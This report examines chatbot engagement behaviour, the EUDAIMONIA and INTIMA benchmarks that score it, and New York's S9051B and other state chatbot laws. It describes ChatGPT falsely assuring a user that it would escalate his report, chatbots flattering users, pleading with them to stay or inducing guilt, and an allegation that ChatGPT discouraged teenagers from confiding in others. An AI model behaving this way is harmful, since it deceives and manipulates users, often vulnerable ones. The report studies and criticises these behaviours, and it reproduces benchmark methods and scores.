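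Whether these errors matter depends on how the assistant responds to a flag. If it gives the number of a crisis line, then in every 10,000 conversations, 485 people get one while they are writing a sad short story or complaining about a printer. If it acts like a close friend, those 485 people get simulated intimacy they didn't want. If it only stops ending its replies with offers, avoids agreeing too readily and asks what would help, someone complaining about a printer would hardly notice.

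Safety flags are also useless unless the developer acts on them. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it would escalate the conversation inside OpenAI. In mid-2026, OpenAI added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec.

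The tools in Brooks's case flagged what the chatbot wrote, which may be a more promising approach than trying to assess the user's state of mind. A developer can detect that its chatbot has told a man he can't die without deciding whether he is deluded. It is also much easier to recognise an engagement hook, such as a reply that pleads with a user to stay, than to work out from the user's messages whether he is lonely.

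### Letting users decide

Users know things that no detector can infer, such as whether a long conversation tonight is a treat or a bad habit. Settings let them act on that knowledge and avoid the paternalism that OpenAI warns against. They also let users choose in advance. Elgan describes a Study Hours feature that turns study mode on by default during periods that a teenager or parent selects. A student who expects to want answers at nine in the evening can schedule study mode at five, so that the chatbot won't give them to her straight away.

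An adult could do the same with companionship. Someone who tends to stay up talking to the assistant might set it to say goodnight at eleven and offer nothing more. It would be odd to call this restriction paternalistic, since he would have asked for it himself.

People may not choose what is good for them. If participants in the British trial could have set the chatbot's warmth themselves, many would probably have chosen the moderate setting, which they liked best but which also made them most attached. A month of light use did them no measurable harm, but the people most likely to turn the warmth up are probably those who plan to talk for longer.

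Settings also have practical problems. The TechRadar writer who wanted fewer closing offers found that the obvious switch had no effect. Someone who set the tone for help with a job application is unlikely to change it before writing about a bereavement. Most people will never touch the settings, so they will get whatever behavior the developer chose as the default.

### One restrained default

The remaining approach is to give everyone the same assistant, polite and attentive but not intimate. One argument for this is that the 30 people whom the detector missed would get an assistant already suitable for someone in distress. A system that relies on detection would treat them as it treats ordinary users, including with closing offers and jokes. A single restrained default also means that the developer doesn't have to guess correctly about anyone, and an auditor needs to check only one pattern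 of behaviour.

The British trial suggests that most users would lose little if chatbots were more restrained, since warmth did not make the chatbot more helpful on average or leave people better off after a month.

The objection is that one manner can't suit everyone. People in the trial found the coldest chatbot less helpful for emotional topics than for political ones. A person who has just lost her father may read a businesslike reply and think nobody wants to hear about it. She might then stop talking about him, or move to a companion app that pleads with her to stay. A restrained chatbot also can't tutor well, because a student needs questions that would irritate a manager who asked for a summary.

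Some of this objection disappears if a restrained chatbot can still be warm. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a user writes that he feels a little lonely tonight. OpenAI approves a reply that expresses sympathy, offers to talk about what's on his mind or about something else, and asks what would help most. It rejects one in which the chatbot wishes it could hold him and says that talking to him makes it so happy. The approved reply is kind and invites him to continue, and he would lose very little if the assistant never wrote anything warmer unless asked.

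For a general-purpose assistant, this default seems the most sensible place to begin, because it reaches the people whom every other method misses. Deployers and users could then add what a task requires, such as a tutor's hints or a character for a story. Based on what it infers from the conversation, the model could also be more patient, ask what would help or suggest calling a friend, all of which are harmless if the inference is wrong. A guess that someone is lonely would be a poor reason to simulate affection, because even if the guess is right, lonely people are the most likely to become attached.

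## Benchmarks that score engagement behaviour

A developer that makes its assistant restrained by default needs to check that each release stays that way, but people cannot read enough replies to do this themselves. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks that send the same messages to many models and score the replies by fixed rules. The most detailed benchmark for this purpose is *EUDAIMONIA*, which researchers at two Californian universities released in May 2026 and have since extended with newer models and longer conversations.

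### The Social AI Design Code

To decide what counts as a fault, the researchers asked psychologists which chatbot behaviours worried them most, discussed the answers with safety staff at several AI laboratories, and worked with attorneys in lawsuits over harm to young users. The result is the *Social AI Design Code*. The benchmark tests nine of its requirements, all of which a judge can assess from a single reply.

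| Principle | What the chatbot should not do |
|---|---|
| Be clear about not being human | Imitate human hesitation or slang; write "we humans"; fail to say it is an AI when a user treats it as a person |
| Protect human relationships | Invent a personal life; claim emotions; go along with false beliefs; flatter; offer itself as a replacement for people |
| Avoid prolonging use for its own sake | Use engagement hooks |

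The last requirement is based on a principle about the user's welfare, but the judge's instructions define a hook as a tactic that goes beyond what the user "actually asked for" and don't mention what the user needs. That omission matters little in small talk, but students often need practice they haven't asked for.

### From real conversations to a test

The researchers built and ran the benchmark in five steps:

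1. They took 1.4 million English opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A small AI model picked out about 561,000 that looked like casual chat.
2. Stronger models searched ChatGPT's replies for violations and found 1,047 candidates. Removing duplicates and other unsuitable messages left 322.
3. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered each message again. Whenever one of them broke a requirement, that message and requirement became a *check*.
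4. Other models rewrote messages that had narrowly missed selection, keeping the topic and tone but making a violation more likely. This added 647 messages.
5. Each model under test answered all 969 messages once, without a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the replies on 3,147 checks.

The *violation rate* is the share of checks that a model fails. It is much higher than the rate in everyday use, because every message had already caused at least one model to fail. The search in step 2 found only about one candidate per 500 casual conversations, though its early filters probably missed many.

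The researchers also tested whether people could tell the rewritten messages from real ones. Seven people saw them in pairs and picked the real message 29% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the participants seem to have found the rewrites more human than the real messages. This suggests that the two probably do differ in some way, although the researchers conclude that they are indistinguishable. The difference may not matter much for comparing models, since models that did well on one kind of message generally did well on the other.

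Six people labelled 180 replies to check the judge, with two people labelling each reply. Claude agreed with them 82% of the time, and they agreed with each other 87% of the time.

### What the scores show

The paper covers 26 models, the newest from September 2026. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Checks failed, first reply | Messages with at least one failure | Checks failed, longer conversations |
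|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 40.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 51.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 61.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 64.1% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 68.2% | 37.5% |

Grok 3 had the worst score, 67.3%, and Grok 4.7 had the best, so their maker, xAI, went from last place to first in 19 months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra failed more checks than Grok 4.7, although both do better on general tests of ability. The first-reply messages have been public since May, so a developer could have trained a later model on them. But the researchers kept the longer conversations private, and Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra also came first and second on those.

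Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason made almost no difference. It failed 30.8% of checks without extended thinking and 30.9% when it could use up to 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to think before replying. The researchers infer that these faults don't come from poor reasoning. However, nobody had told the model about the Design Code, so the result doesn't show whether extra thinking would help a model follow rules it had been given.

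The longer conversations are 229 real exchanges of two to five turns, in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one wasn't. Thirteen of the 15 models with both scores did worse on these conversations than on first replies. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because each model gave two or three replies per conversation and failed a check if any of them broke the requirement. The earlier replies in each conversation also came from ChatGPT, so a model may have copied a style it wouldn't have used on its own.

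A smaller experiment avoids the scoring problem by reporting a failure rate for each turn. An AI model played the user in 270 conversations with three older models. Of the checks that a model passed in its first reply, it failed 25.6% in its second reply and 31.5% in its fourth. Of the checks it failed in its first reply, it failed 82% again at least once in the next three replies. Testing only first replies therefore gives some warning of later failures but misses many of them.

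### Engagement hooks on their own

A model can score well overall and still use many hooks, because only about 16% of first-reply checks are about hooks. The share is higher for unaltered messages (23.8%, according to the *EUDAIMONIA* project page) and longer conversations (26%).

Across all 26 models, Claude found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. Claude Opus 4.6's own rate was 36.3% without extended thinking and 34.1% with the largest thinking allowance. Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate.

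These figures depend heavily on which model is the judge. Given the same instructions and replies, GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the replies. Claude agreed with the human labels on hooks 82.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for GPT-5.4, which is little better than chance. But only 20 of the labelled replies concerned hooks, and the researchers had refined their instructions until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading. The overall ranking of models is much more reliable, since it hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge.

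The two people who labelled each reply for hooks agreed 95% of the time, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an enforceable rule. But they were deciding whether a reply matched a written description, and they might have disagreed much more about whether it was bad for the user.

When the researchers paraphrased messages without changing their meaning, the verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other requirement. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. Either way, a single reply is poor evidence of how a model usually behaves.

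### How other benchmarks differ

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, start from what users do. From 53 Reddit posts about AI companionship, they drew up a list of behaviours such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people. AI models then wrote 368 test messages covering 31 of these behaviours. Another model, Qwen-3, looked for three kinds of response:

- **Companionship-reinforcing:** the chatbot flatters the user, claims feelings, presents itself as better than people or tries to keep the user talking.
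- **Boundary-maintaining:** it points out that it is a program, declines a human role or suggests a friend or professional.
- **Neutral:** it deals with the request without affecting the relationship, or goes off topic.

*INTIMA* can label a single reply as both reinforcing companionship and maintaining boundaries. It therefore records when a chatbot does something protective, whereas the other benchmark records only faults. All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Those models are now old, but one finding bears directly on context. The models kept a similar supportive tone whether a user expressed casual friendship or intense attachment. They explained their limits when a user said the chatbot was "growing", so they could set boundaries, but they often didn't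 when someone was becoming dependent.

*INTIMA* also has difficulty with context, because it counts follow-up questions as a retention strategy when they go beyond the information a user needs. Chu and colleagues, who audited chatbots' replies to vulnerable users, wanted chatbots to keep asking such questions. *INTIMA* might mark a chatbot down for asking a grieving user what her father was like, a question that Chu and colleagues would praise. Neither study measured whether users felt better afterwards.

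The comparison table in *EUDAIMONIA* includes two other benchmarks with explicit principles, both from 2025. DarkBench uses artificial prompts to test for dark patterns, including sycophancy and attempts to seem human. HumaneBench covers these two behaviours only partly. According to its subtitle, it tests "humane defaults and bidirectional steerability", meaning how a model behaves by default and how far instructions can move it in either direction. Steerability is relevant here because deployers adapt a model to its context mainly through instructions. Neither benchmark uses messages that real people typed to a chatbot.

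### The same rule for a tutor and a companion

The instructions to the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* list eight kinds of hook, any one of which counts as a violation. The list includes calls to action such as "Give it a shot and report back!" The table shows how the instructions, taken literally, apply to four invented cases.

| Situation | Reply | Verdict | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student has solved one equation with hints | "Try 4(x − 1) = 2x + 6 and tell me what you get." | Hook, unless she asked for practice | Shows whether she can work alone |
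| She has solved eight in a row and has an essay due | The same | The same | Almost none |
| A companion user has a job interview tomorrow | "Come back and tell me how it went!" | Hook | Depends on who else he can tell |
| He has asked for a chatty friend, and returns after a week | "I thought you forgot about me." | Allowed | Makes him feel guilty |

The first two cases get the same verdict, although the student needs the exercise in only one of them. The instructions exempt an invitation to return if it concerns a concrete task, but the exemption doesn't cover calls to action, such as setting an exercise.

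The verdict on the third case is easier to defend, because the companion could simply wish the user luck. But if the user has nobody else to tell, he may be glad of the invitation.

The fourth case shows the exception for users who explicitly ask for a chatty friend, a companion or a persona that is always available. The exception rightly lets people choose, but it is too narrow. The judge sees only what users typed, so it misses the choice they made by downloading a companion app. The exception is also too broad because it covers every kind of hook on the list, and someone who asks for a chatty friend hasn't asked to feel guilty. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiments were often angry about similar pleading.

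Few cases like these appear in the benchmark. Selecting for casual chat removed homework, programming, editing and factual questions, so tutoring and office work are largely untested. It also removed role-play and requests to act as a character, which are a large part of what people do with companion apps. The benchmark mostly tests how an assistant with no instructions handles casual conversation, so schools and employers shouldn't use its scores to choose a tutor or work assistant.

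The rule can be too strict even within casual conversation. A third of the messages concern personal development, such as habits and motivation. If someone wants to start running, a chatbot that says "Try ten minutes tomorrow and tell me how it went" could provide the accountability that some users of the Bloom health app valued.

### Defaults and risks

The researchers partly address this by writing that each requirement sets a model's default behaviour, which an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. This is close to the restrained default that suits a general-purpose assistant. It works less well for a tutor, because many students aren't adults and few would think to ask for exercises they don't enjoy. A teacher or school would have to override the default for them, but the benchmark can't represent a deployer's instructions.

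They see violations as precursors of harm, and don't claim that a single violation harms anyone. As support, they cite court cases in which young users died or became involved in sexual relationships with chatbots, research on what makes people like and become attached to one another, and widespread public concern. They concede that the court cases are too few to establish the risk statistically, but point out that companies often recall other products after only a few deaths.

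That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it supports some requirements better than others. The psychological research covers self-disclosure, shared emotion, agreement and flattery, but not closing offers or invitations to report back. Even for warmth, the British trial found more attachment but no detectable effect on emotional health after a month. A hook rate therefore measures how often a model does something that might be risky, but the size of that risk is unknown.

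### What a context-sensitive test would need

A better test could begin by sending a model the same user message, such as "Thanks, that worked," under four system prompts that describe the product as a tutor, an office assistant, a companion or a therapy chatbot. Each prompt would be tested with two conversation histories, one in which continuing would help the user and one in which it wouldn't. Differences between the eight replies would show whether the model responds to the product's purpose, the user's situation or neither.

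A benchmark would have to count the times a model fails to encourage a user who would benefit from continuing, as well as the times it uses hooks to keep a user engaged. Suppose three models each face 100 cases, and encouraging the user to continue would help in 50 of them.

| Model | Hooks | Missed opportunities | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourages | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| Always encourages | 50 | 0 | 50% |
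| Uses some judgment | 10 | 10 | 80% |

A test that counts only hooks would rank the first model highest, even though it would abandon every student after one equation.

Someone also has to decide which cases belong in which half. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a process in which experts without technical training can propose measures, and experts also rate the scenarios, the simulated conversations and the judge's verdicts. A maths teacher could then set the standard for tutors, and a clinician could set it for therapy chatbots. But the experts could share a mistaken belief about what helps, and simulated conversations can't show whether real people would learn algebra or recover from panic.

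The test therefore has to measure outcomes in real people. Researchers could randomly assign users of each product to a version that encourages them to continue or one that stops when the request is complete. They would compare students' results on exams taken without AI, office workers' total time to a correct result, and patients' symptoms some months later. For companion chatbots, they could ask users the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, and track their sleep and time with friends.

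Such trials would have to be large, because testing whether encouragement works differently in two contexts takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. No developer could repeat them for every release. Researchers could instead run them occasionally, use the results to correct the experts' standards, and leave routine checks to an automated judge.

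## Laws that restrict chatbot features by purpose and age

Some chatbot behaviours that lower benchmark scores will soon be illegal in New York. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which bars twelve kinds of chatbot feature for users under 18 and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked. The law exempts chatbots that serve certain narrow purposes.

### Which chatbots the law covers

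New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) limits it to systems designed to simulate a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot must do all three to be covered, so an assistant that never asks unprompted how a user feels falls outside the law.

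S9051B applies much more broadly. The text that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The name is misleading because the definition fits spreadsheet assistants as well as companion chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that no court or regulator has yet applied the definition to a general-purpose assistant. Still, the wording seems to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

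This breadth makes sense because a law that covered only products sold as companions would miss many of the conversations in which young people seek emotional support. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by the research organisation RAND in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

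### The twelve features

Three of the twelve features would be hard to defend in any product: promoting suicide, self-harm or drug abuse; producing sexually explicit material; and encouraging users to keep secrets or isolate themselves. A fourth is deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine, and a fifth category lets the attorney general add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. The other seven have more to do with how a chatbot normally behaves. The replies in the table are invented, and the grouping is an interpretation of the text, not a legal ruling.

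| Barred feature | Probably barred | Probably allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that it is human, alive or has human emotions | "I missed you!" | "Welcome back." |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "I'm your teacher now." | "This app covers algebra." |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | "I think *Emma* is her best novel." | "Many critics prefer *Emma*." |
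| Flattery or sycophancy | "You're a genius!" | "Both sides equal 39, so that's correct." |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | "Are you feeling lonely tonight?" | "How can I help you today?" |
| Using health or other personal details from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago | "How did your sister's exam go?" | "Last time we stopped at question six." |
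| Engagement that overrides safety | Carrying on a role-play when the chatbot's own rules require a crisis message | "Would you like a checklist?" |

The limit on memory can apply before twelve hours have passed. If a teenager closes the app and comes back an hour later, that is probably a new session, so the chatbot could no longer mention the exam. The twelve-hour limit matters only in a session longer than that. Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. But the law's text restricts only the use of this information, so a company could still store it.

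The clause on engagement applies only when a chatbot's output optimises engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's own safety guardrails. Ordinary closing offers and follow-up questions remain legal for users of any age. Because the clause depends on each company's own guardrails, it would least restrict the companies that have few of them.

The list covers some messages that delay a goodbye, but probably not others. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal and suggests that the chatbot has human feelings. "One more thing before you go" claims no feeling or relationship, so it would probably be legal, even though this kind of teaser kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. S9051B therefore mainly restricts relationship-seeking behaviour, and a company could drop all of that and still use engagement hooks.

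Some of the wording also covers behaviour that isn't meant to create attachment. A history chatbot that answers questions in the role of Abraham Lincoln suggests that it is a real human being. So does a language app that plays a Spanish waiter, though the waiter is fictional. A court might decide that no student would be misled, but the clause doesn't require anyone to be misled.

The law does not define flattery, sycophancy or "matters personal to the user". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, says this makes it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Telling a student that her correct answer is correct isn't flattery in ordinary English, but saying "Great effort!" after a careless attempt might be.

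### Age checks and penalties

Under the law, a company may provide a barred feature only if it doesn't know that the user is a minor and has used a permitted method to establish that the user isn't one. A company that removes the barred features for everyone doesn't have to check anyone's age. The law is therefore less absolute than Yanes's report, after the signing, that companies must verify users' ages.

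This is close to the restrained default that suits a general-purpose assistant, except that adults have to prove their age before they can change it. Until state regulations on age checks are in force, a company that wants to offer the features must follow these rules:

- It must offer at least two methods, including one that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.
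- It can believe a user who says he is under 18, but can't rely on his word that he is an adult.
- It must delete the information straight after the check, unless another law requires it to keep it.

The British trial suggests that an adult who refuses the check would lose little if the chatbot only became less affectionate. He could lose more from the limit on memory. For example, a man with diabetes who plans his meals with an assistant would have to describe his condition again in every session.

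Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek damages, a company's profits from the violation, the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it, and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. For a chatbot that flatters 1,000 teenagers, the maximum penalty would be $25,000 if the feature counts as one violation, or $25 million if each teenager counts as a separate violation.

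It is also unclear whether a single bad reply violates the law, which bars "design features" that generate certain outputs "at any point" in an interaction. "Design features" suggests something the company built in, while "at any point" suggests that one lapse counts. The ambiguity matters because even the best model in the EUDAIMONIA benchmark had lapses.

The bill as passed takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Levy, Yanes and LaCasse all reported that date when Hochul signed it. Bot Mutiny cites one news report that gave 1 June instead, and notes that the Senate's page lists an approval memo for the bill. Companies should plan for January for now, but the date could still change, because New York governors sometimes use these memos to record changes they have agreed with the legislature.

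### What the exemptions require

The law exempts a chatbot that a company makes available "solely" for one of three purposes. The 2025 companion law has similar exemptions, but its conditions are easier to meet.

| Purpose | 2025 companion law | S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | A business uses it solely for this | Solely for this, and unable to respond on other topics |
| Efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance | "Primarily designed and marketed" for this | Solely for this, and unable to respond on other topics |
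| Internal business purposes or employee productivity | A business uses it solely for this | Solely for this |

The change in the second row matters most. Under the 2025 law, the maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that it designs and markets the product mainly for efficiency and research. Under S9051B, the maker would also have to prevent the assistant from discussing anything else, which would defeat the purpose of a general-purpose product.

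**An algebra-only tutor** may not be exempt, because the law has no exemption for education. The tutor isn't customer service, and if it makes students solve equations themselves, it is hardly an efficiency improvement. Its maker would probably rely on the exemption for "technical assistance". Algebra is a technical subject, but the phrase more often means expert help with a product or project. The law doesn't define it, so it's unclear whether the tutor would qualify.

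Even if algebra qualifies, the tutor must be unable to respond on other topics. On a literal reading, it loses its exemption if a student finds a prompt that gets it to talk about football, or if it gives a crisis line to a student who writes that she wants to die. A judge would probably try to avoid the second result, but a simple exception for emergencies would have removed the doubt.

The tutor could still teach without the exemption. It could make the student do the work by asking what she would try first, giving hints and setting another equation. It could not flatter her, present itself as her teacher or bring up last week's exam nerves. Remembering that she confuses signs when she expands a bracket seems safer, though under a strict reading even that might count as a personal matter.

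A general-purpose assistant used for homework has no exemption, even if a student asks only about algebra all year, because it can still talk about anything. The restrictions therefore apply to every conversation, unlike the approach in which a model adjusts its manner to what the user is doing. This protects a student who moves from homework to confiding in the assistant, because the company doesn't have to change the assistant's behavior in time.

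The exemption for internal use probably doesn't cover an assistant provided by a public school. An earlier version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), extended that exemption to state and local government agencies, which might have included public schools. The final version covers only a "business entity". A private school might argue that it is a business entity and that lessons are an internal purpose, but the argument would be weak because students aren't employees.

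**An office coding tool** is the easiest case. If an employer provides it solely for staff to do their jobs, it is exempt even if it can discuss personal matters such as divorce, because the internal-use exemption has no limit on topics. The exemption also covers a 17-year-old intern's use at work, but not her own subscription at home. Coding help fits "technical assistance" better than algebra does, but to rely on that exemption, the company would have to keep the tool from discussing anything else.

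The intern is the same age in both places and may send the same messages. The tool's provider and purpose differ, so for her the law depends on the deployment context rather than the context of use. That is defensible if employers supervise work tools and don't want to prolong conversations. But an intern could also become attached to a friendly coding assistant at the office, and the law would allow her employer's chatbot to tell her it had missed her.

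### Companion laws in other states

S9051B came after twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Three lawyers compare those laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). New York's 2025 law and the laws in California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

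Most of these laws, including California's SB 243, cover only chatbots that act like humans and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All the laws except Hawaii's exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game.

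The laws also differ in when they treat a user as a child. SB 243 applies its rules for children only when a company actually knows that the user is a minor, as *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the New York business group The Business Council, notes. Most of the other laws that protect minors also apply when the company has reason to know. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages by commercially reasonable methods, though in Georgia the duty depends on the risk of sexually explicit content.

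A company therefore benefits under SB 243 if it avoids learning its users' ages, but not under S9051B, which requires it to give users of unknown age the same version as children.

Several of the other states are stricter than New York about engagement itself. Tobey and colleagues report that the rules for minors generally require reasonable measures to prevent manipulative engagement, such as offering points or rewards. New York's S9051B doesn't mention rewards, so a companion app could give a teenager there 50 points for chatting every day, as long as this didn't override a safety guardrail or involve one of the other barred features.

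Purpose still matters under a rule about features, because the same feature can serve different purposes. An algebra app could award points for each message, which encourages a student to keep typing, or for each equation solved without hints, which encourages her to learn algebra. A regulator could distinguish these rewards by asking what earns the points. A rule against all rewards would remove both, and the app's label alone wouldn't show which one it uses.

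"Reasonable measures" is a more forgiving standard than the one in New York's S9051B. A company that tests its chatbot, fixes the faults it finds and responds to complaints could meet it even if the chatbot occasionally flatters a child. S9051B has no reasonable-efforts provision, so to avoid liability the same company would depend on the attorney general's restraint or on a court reading "design feature" narrowly. The stricter standard gives companies a stronger reason to prevent lapses, but it may also lead them to remove useful features they can't control perfectly.

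Connecticut uses a third approach, which bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. The rule applies to what the chatbot can do rather than to each reply, so a company might break the law before any child has had a harmful conversation. But almost any language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough to get one, so how broadly the law applies will depend largely on how courts interpret "foreseeable".

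California added a second law in September 2026. Levy reports that companies must assess a chatbot's risks to children, show what they have done about them and submit to an independent audit. LaCasse adds that the law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires more parental controls. Auditors could examine how a particular product affects its users, which isn't possible with a list of phrases alone. But audits depend on standards, and researchers still disagree about whether asking a distressed user a follow-up question is good support or a way to keep them chatting.

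### Laws on AI therapy

Several of the companion laws also prohibit companies from presenting a chatbot as a mental health professional. Colorado's extends the ban to other professions, including dietitians and attorneys. At least eight other state laws deal only with chatbots that are designed for mental health care or claim they can provide it. Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Utah and Illinois as the first three, followed by Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont.

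These restrictions on professional claims depend on purpose because they apply when a company says or implies what its chatbot is for. They can protect someone who might otherwise trust a chatbot as she would a licensed therapist, but they do less to control how it talks to her. A general-purpose assistant that never claims to offer therapy can still give her the same reassurance every night, whereas a product built for treatment is more likely to have a plan for stopping.

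For teenagers in New York, S9051B adds restrictions that would affect treatment much more than tutoring, and it has no exemption for therapy. Suppose a 16-year-old has stopped going to the supermarket after a panic attack. A treatment chatbot could teach him about panic and answer his questions. But it could not use health information from an earlier session to remind him the next day that his task is to spend ten minutes in the supermarket. Separate rules would prevent it from asking unprompted how frightened he feels and from describing itself as his therapist.

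A human therapist does all of these things, so the law blocks parts of treatment that may help a patient recover. The legislature had some reason to be cautious, since Therabot's trial recruited adults and relied on staff to catch unsafe replies. No comparable evidence shows that an unsupervised chatbot can treat teenagers. But a narrow exemption for trials or for treatment under a clinician's supervision would let researchers test whether chatbots can treat them.

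Connecticut's companion chatbot law comes close to this. It forbids offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably provide mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions.

### Why the sponsors wanted the law

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez wrote the bill with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, the group that later criticised ChatGPT for Teens. She argues in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that delay leaves more children open to exploitation. Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that they feel guilty and keep talking.

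Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, pointed to the death of Adam Raine (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents, the authorities or friends about problems (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). If this is true, the clause on secrecy and isolation directly addresses it.

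The case for the other restrictions is more speculative, because neither of the two month-long trials of chatbots' manner included teenagers. Lawmakers may reasonably decide not to wait for a trial that does, since giving teenagers a clingier chatbot as an experiment would be hard to justify. They could still compare teenagers' sleep and time with friends before and after January, or compare teenagers in their state with those in a similar state that has no such law.

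### The Business Council's objection

The Business Council argues that the bill would in effect ban minors from using increasingly essential tools, including tutoring apps, reading and language programmes, accessibility tools, coding assistants and shopping assistants. It wrote its memo about an earlier version of the bill, and some of its complaints no longer apply. The final text doesn't ban the words "I" and "me" or let individual users sue. It also no longer names developers among the responsible parties, which partly answers the complaint that a laboratory could be liable for a deployer's product.

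The Business Council also fears that "How can I help you today?" would count as an emotional question, but that doesn't fit the text, because the question is about what the user wants, not how she feels. The memo also gives the example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer". This may well be a personal opinion, but the student would learn more if the tutor told her which step she got right.

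The Business Council is right that the definition covers tutors and that the law has no exemption for education. But the law bars a set of features, so a homework tool without them can stay on the market. Even a supporter of the bill, the NAACP's New York conference, calls chatbots "powerful learning supports". The danger is that a small company might stop serving minors in New York rather than risk $25,000 over the meaning of "flattery", even if a lawyer would probably have told it that its tutor was legal.

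The objection about accessibility is harder to answer. Suppose a 15-year-old with dyslexia tells a reading assistant that she needs short sentences. If the assistant keeps its sentences short for her the next day, it is using information about her health or well-being from an earlier session. Her school could perhaps supply the setting instead, because the clause covers only information "acquired from the user". It would make more sense to let the assistant remember anything she has asked it to remember for accessibility.

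A separate New York law on online platforms offers a model for a better exemption. From January 2027, it will exclude some game characters from its definition of an AI companion. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*, an excluded character must keep to the game's fiction and not "initiate, encourage, or sustain" conversation about the user's real life, emotions or personal affairs. The legislature could write a similar exemption for tutors. It would seem to cover a tutor that gave a crisis line once and returned to algebra, but it would not cover one that asked every evening about a student's loneliness.

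### The case for targeted safeguards

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that deaths and other recent harms show a need for regulation but wants narrower rules. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for clear definitions with exemptions, better parental controls, standards for AI that offers licensed professional services, and specific rules for conversations about suicide. She opposes age checks for all users and advises lawmakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy".

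Her advice on definitions applies well to S9051B, because the terms "technical assistance" and "flattery" are unclear. Her argument on sycophancy is weaker if she means that the law should leave it alone, because flattery can mislead a beginner. A narrower rule could forbid a tutor from calling a wrong answer right, or a companion from praising a plan to stop eating, without leaving companies unsure whether a chatbot may say "Nice work."

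Ambrose proposes a *child flag* instead of age checks. A parent would switch it on once in a phone's settings, and the phone would signal to apps and websites that the user is a minor. She would also leave time limits to parents instead of setting them in law, so families could allow a long tutoring session but end a companion chat at 9 p.m.

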